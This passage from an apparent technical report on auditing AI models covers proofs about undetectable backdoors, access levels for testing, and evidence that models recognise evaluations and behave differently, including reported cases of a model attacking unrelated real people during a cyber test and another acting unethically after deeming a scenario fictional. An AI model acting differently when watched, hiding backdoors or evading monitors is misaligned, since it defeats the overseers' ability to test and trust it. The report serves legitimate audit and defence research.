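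A fourth theorem appears to show that white-box access removes the problem. The analyst has a probe that reads the model's internal state and reports whether it has registered a trigger. If α₀ is the share of trigger-free inputs that the probe correctly passes and α₁ the share of triggers that it catches, the quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the deployment loss to within *e*, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava says it is enough to collect

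*m* = (18/(γ²*e*²)) × ln(12/η)

deployment inputs, and the same number of test inputs. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that makes about 62,000 of each.

The tester in the other theorems never receives a deployment input. A black-box tester who received random deployment inputs and could grade the answers would need only about 740 of them to reach the same precision, by the same inequality that Srivastava uses. So the theorem does not show that the advantage comes from looking inside the model.

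The figure of 62,000 is also doubtful. The method uses the test inputs to estimate how harmful triggered answers are. In the worked example, 62,000 inputs would contain about six triggers, which would be hard to pick out from the roughly 6,200 false alarms the probe would raise. A good probe might still be very useful in practice, but this theorem is poor evidence for that.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

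*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on past applications that the company never saw, but it is harder to check whether the company kept a way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

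They prove two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first applies to any classifier, but only against testers who are limited to queries. A tester who can query both the clean and backdoored versions still has no practical way to find an input on which the two differ. Even after seeing examples of altered inputs that trigger the backdoor, the tester cannot produce a new one.

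Goldwasser and colleagues' result is a much stronger barrier than Srivastava's bound for random testing, because it holds however cleverly the tester chooses the queries. But it does not cover a tester who can read the weights, and they call it a relatively weak guarantee.

The second result does defeat white-box inspection. An inspector with the full network and its training data cannot do noticeably better than guess whether it has a backdoor, unless the inspector can also solve mathematical problems believed to be intractable. But the result covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. In both, most of the internal numbers are set at random and training adjusts only the last step. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be hidden this well with the training methods behind today's large models.

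For a large modern classifier, then, the proven limit applies only to queries. No theorem rules out finding such a backdoor with white-box tools, but today's tools might still miss it. Both results concern classifiers, and extending them to models that write text would take further work.

### A formal ranking of access

If even full access can fail, in what sense is it better than queries? *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise answer for models that predict probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will pay late.

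Their test involves a distinguisher, an algorithm that receives a person and an outcome and tries to tell whether the outcome really happened or came from the model's own prediction. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) restates the basic definition. Written out, a predictor passes with tolerance τ if every distinguisher *d* in a chosen class satisfies

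|P(*d* accepts a real outcome) − P(*d* accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ τ

Suppose a model predicts that every borrower has a 30% chance of paying late, but the actual rate is 20% in one town and 40% in another of the same size. A distinguisher that ignores the towns can't separate the real data from the simulated data, because 30% of borrowers pay late in both. One that accepts only late payers from the first town accepts 10% of the real cases and 15% of the simulated ones, so the model fails for any tolerance below 0.05.

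The definition becomes stricter as the distinguisher gets more access to the model:

| Level | What the distinguisher gets, besides a person and an outcome |
|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The model's prediction for that person |
| Oracle access | The model's predictions for anyone it asks about |
| Code access | The complete description of the model |

Srivastava matches random testing to sample access, adaptive testing to oracle access (called black-box access in this report), and white-box testing to code access.

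A distinguisher can ignore information it does not need, so a model that passes at one level also passes at every less demanding level. In this sense, weights are at least as useful as queries, and freely chosen queries are at least as useful as random ones. Dwork and colleagues show how to build predictors that pass at each level, and prove that the stricter levels can require a lot of computation.

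The ranking does not measure how much an auditor gains by moving up a level. In the second result on backdoors, an inspector with all the code gains nothing useful from it. Dwork and colleagues also compare a model with reality, while an auditor looking for a backdoor compares a suspect model with a clean one. The ranking is useful mainly for stating what a test result covers, much as Casper and colleagues want auditors always to state what access they had.

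### Models that recognise tests

A language model's behaviour can also stay hidden from auditors without cryptography, as with the planted loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied. Fixed sets of prompts exposed the loyalty in 0% of attempts before the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and in 0% to 17% afterwards, depending on the model and the technique.

A model that recognises tests may not need a planted trigger. If it behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, the absence of test-like features acts as the trigger. This absence is rare in tests and common in deployment, which is the situation in Srivastava's first theorem. If the model recognised every test from some source, ε would be zero, and adding tests from that source would not change the bound.

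The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

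According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. But a model could consider in every run whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

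*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. It also measures how well models can distinguish these tests from real deployment. In later results, UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage from Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7. It cautioned that this did not show the models would never undermine safety work, because they might have recognised the test and because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

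Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models, using interpretability tools to read the activations behind its audit transcripts. A judge scored how strongly the activations suggested that the model recognised a test. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the signs of recognition were connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company said very little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

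*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

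*Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes acted unethically while clearly reasoning that the scenario was fictional. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 behaved as intended in the same scenarios.

Such failures should be taken seriously even when they look like play-acting. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's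 reasoning mentions that the scenario is simulated.

A model may behave differently when it takes an input for a test, so test results can be better or worse than its ordinary behaviour, and you cannot tell which from a transcript alone. Results that are too good are the dangerous ones for someone relying on a clean record. The size of this error is hard to measure because it requires a second set of observations that the model does not take for a test.

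### Remedies that need only inputs and outputs

One way to get such observations is to make test inputs more like real ones. This raises ε in Srivastava's bound. If realistic inputs made the trigger in the worked case appear in one test in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the bound after 1,000 tests would fall from 0.226 to about 0.00001.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, describes a method in which the developer takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond in place of the old one. The method uses only the new model's answers, but few people outside the developer have the conversations. The conversations also come from people using an earlier model, so they will not contain a trigger that first appears after the new release.

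Testers have to imitate situations for which they have no suitable records. UK AISI has extended Petri with software that simulates realistic deployment environments. Testers will have to keep improving these imitations as models get better at detecting artificial details.

Monitoring the model after release uses real inputs rather than imitations, so ε equals δ, and it would expose an unsafe model that misbehaves on every deployment input almost at once. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that check an agent's actions and outputs for mistakes or unauthorised steps, and can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. It also cautions that many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

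Monitoring leaves open the risk that real users will encounter the behaviour before anyone else does. A monitor that can block an action before it takes effect reduces this risk, but only for actions it flags as harmful. A customer can monitor only its own traffic, while a provider can monitor everyone's.

Some monitors also read the model's reasoning. Customers of the leading models cannot see this reasoning, and even providers may learn less from it than they used to. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. If a model can work out more without writing it down, a monitor has to rely more on the model's actions.

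Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence against backdoors that depend on very small changes to an input. The user adds random noise to each input before the model receives it, hoping to drown out any such change without having to detect it. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it works only if the user knows roughly how large the change may be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can plan around it, and too much noise makes the classifier useless even on unaltered inputs.

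### Remedies that need internals or training records

A developer with access to the weights can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer can then compare the model's behaviour on the same test inputs with and without the suppression, which ordinary queries do not allow. The comparison depends on having found the right pattern in the activations. If the model also recognises tests in some other way, the corrected rate of misbehaviour will still be too low.

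Auditors can also look for problems in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of the data for signs of concern, and it identified examples of the planted loyalty that their black-box audits had missed. It was less precise when those examples made up a smaller share of the data. An auditor needs the developer's training records to do this, and has to trust that they are complete.

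A customer can also ask the company to prove that it ran an agreed training program correctly, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods for doing this. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the program, because tampering with the random numbers alone is enough for their white-box result. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training.

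Checking the training against an agreed program works only when the customer already knows how to train the model and is just buying computing power. A bank that hires a company for its expertise has no such program, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future work. Training the finished model a little further is an easier precaution that requires the weights but no training records, but they prove that some backdoors would survive it.
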